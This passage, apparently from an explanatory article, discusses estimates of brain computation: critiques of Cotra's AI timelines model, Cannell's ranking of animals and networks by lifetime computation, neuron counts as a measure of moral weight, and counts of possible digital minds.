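David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's article, found a weakness in the step from brains to AI. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 422*, he pointed out that Cotra had estimated human designs to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She drew partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a V100 chip's energy use with the brain's. Most of these would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak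 evidence about the algorithms of 2020. Shor's comparison at least tested an actual AI system, but its result was too uncertain to replace Cotra's estimate.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had argued earlier that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive as soon as the typical forecaster in 2026 expected.

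Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He expected AI to arrive earlier than the model's forecast, because he thought either the existing approach would work quickly or someone would find a better one. Events have supported him on timing. But Alexander finds that larger networks kept improving in fairly predictable ways, and he doesn't count the 2024 arrival of models that reason at length before answering as the break Yudkowsky predicted.

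In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, she expected AI to outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. Her more recent forecasts are based on what AI systems can do rather than on estimates of the brain's computation. In January 2026, she guessed that by the end of the year AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, she thought the length of those tasks would exceed 100 hours, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). This method also has errors, but it doesn't require an estimate of how many FLOP it takes to match a synapse.

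### Ranking brains and networks by total computation

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, proposed ranking animals and AI systems together by multiplying the computation each one does per second by the time it spends learning. For a brain, this gives the total computation over a lifetime, and for a network, the computation used in training.

| System | Total computation (FLOP) |
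|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 1e11 |
| Honeybee | 1e17 |
| AlexNet | 5e17 |
| CLIP, a large vision model | 1e21 |
| Monkey visual cortex | 1e21 |
| Cat | 2e21 |
| Raven | 2e22 |
| VPT, which plays the game *Minecraft* | 5e22 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 |
| Human | 1e25 |

The totals rise with ability among the animals and, roughly, among the networks. Cannell concluded that AI would match people between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032. His date is much earlier than Cotra's largely because he treats a human childhood and education as equivalent to training, and they involve far less computation than most of her estimates.

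Ranking animals and AI systems together depends on judgement. AlexNet ranks above the honeybee, although it only labels photographs, while a bee flies, navigates and communicates. Cannell thought VPT's intelligence was between a cat's and a raven's, because it could collect the materials for a diamond tool in *Minecraft*. Shah, who was helping to run a *Minecraft* AI competition, rated it well below a cat. He suspected that VPT had memorised common human strategies, and pointed out that games are much less varied than the real world. A ranking can't test whether computation predicts intelligence if people disagree about which system is more intelligent.

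Total computation limits what a system can learn but doesn't show how much it has learned. Cannell's list includes the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which had done about 5e28 operations, 5,000 times his total for a person, and learned nothing. He allowed for this by also tracking how much each system can store and how much data it learns from, both of which are zero for Ethereum. GPT-4, which took about 2e25 FLOP to train by outside estimates, had already passed his human total in 2023 without matching people at everything they do.

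### Neurons and moral weight

Someone deciding whether to spend money on helping chickens, fish or people needs a way to compare their interests. Moral weight is the importance of one individual's welfare relative to another's, and some writers have proposed neuron counts as a rough measure of it. Counts are available for many species, and higher ones tend to go with more complex behaviour. People have also argued that more neurons produce more experience, or that a brain needs a minimum number for the abilities that matter morally.

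Weighting by neuron count makes one person equal to about 86,000 honeybees. Weighting by compute gives a similar ratio of about 77,000, using 1e15 FLOP/s for a person and Shor's 1.3e10 FLOP/s for a bee. The two ratios don't independently support each other, because both compute figures come from counting neurons and synapses.

The philosopher Adam Shriver examined the proposal in *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* (2022), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He questioned both parts of the argument from intelligence, because neuron counts are an imperfect guide to intelligence and a more intelligent animal doesn't necessarily suffer more. He also found no good evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the abilities relevant to welfare, or that extra neurons make pleasure and pain more intense. He concluded that neuron counts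 should not be the only measure of moral weight, but could be one of several.

The choice of which neurons to count can reverse a comparison. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but most are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours. If moral weight were proportional to neuron count, an elephant would matter about three times as much as a person when all neurons are counted, but only about a third as much when only cortical neurons are. The long-finned pilot whale would outweigh a person on the cortical count, because it has more than twice as many cortical neurons. Counting every neuron equally would also give the woman born without a cerebellum about a fifth of the usual moral weight, which almost nobody would accept.

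Compute estimates avoid some of these problems because they give little weight to the small, sparsely connected cells of the cerebellum. But they are much less reliable for comparing AI with animals than for comparing animals with one another. If a spike through a synapse actually takes 100 FLOP rather than 1, every animal's total rises by about the same factor. That hardly changes the comparison between a bee and a person, but it changes the comparison between a bee and a computer a hundredfold, because the computer's FLOP are already known.

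### How many digital minds

Brain compute also appears in estimates of how many minds computers could run. The calculation is a division:

Number of minds = total FLOP/s available ÷ FLOP/s per mind

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom imagined a civilisation that had turned the stars of our local supercluster of galaxies into power sources for computers. He assumed 1e13 stars, 1e42 operations per second for each star, and at most 1e17 for a human mind:

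1e13 × 1e42 ÷ 1e17 = 1e38 minds

With Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, the answer would be 1e40. If a digital person required simulating the brain's metabolism, at 1e25 FLOP/s, the answer would be 1e30. Bostrom argued that delaying such a future would lose an enormous number of lives, and his argument holds with any of these numbers.

Smaller questions are more sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computation. A chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation performs up to about 3.6e15 low-precision operations per second. That is equivalent to 360 brains at the low end of Carlsmith's range (1e13 operations per second) and about a twenty-eighth of one brain at the high end (1e17). A data centre with a million such chips could therefore run between 36,000 and 360 million minds. If those minds had welfare, the two ends of that range would call for very different policies.

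The figure also has to match the kind of mind in question. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is an estimate of the compute needed to match human abilities by any method, so it may be far too low for a faithful copy of a particular person. Dividing the hardware's total FLOP/s by it gives the number of systems with human abilities that the hardware could run, some or all of which might have no experiences.

### Why benchmarks are a poor guide to moral status

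A figure scaled up from a narrow-task benchmark is even less suitable for judgements about minds. In the honeybee experiment, a bee that recognised the right picture but went elsewhere out of hunger, caution or interest in something else got the same score as one that saw no difference between the pictures. Someone comparing efficiency would want to correct for these motives, but they matter a great deal when judging the bee's welfare.

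Adding the missing functions to the compute estimate doesn't solve this. Hunger, thirst and the control of body temperature may take so little arithmetic that leaving them out would barely change the estimated FLOP/s. If the capacity to suffer depends on such states, a tiny part of the computation could matter far more morally than the large part that processes images.

Benchmark-based estimates of a brain's computation also fall as engineers make their programs more efficient. At the central estimate of the rate of progress for image classifiers, they fall about a hundredfold in five years. If moral weight were proportional to these estimates, a bee would lose 99% of its moral weight in that time without changing.

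A matching score also doesn't show that two systems work the same way. A bee that learned with sugar rewards can sort photographs as well as a classifier that learned differently. Some philosophers think a program would be conscious if it performed the right kind of computation. On that view, whether the classifier is conscious depends on how it gets its answers, which the score doesn't measure. Others think consciousness requires a living body, so on their view the classifier isn't conscious, however well it scores.
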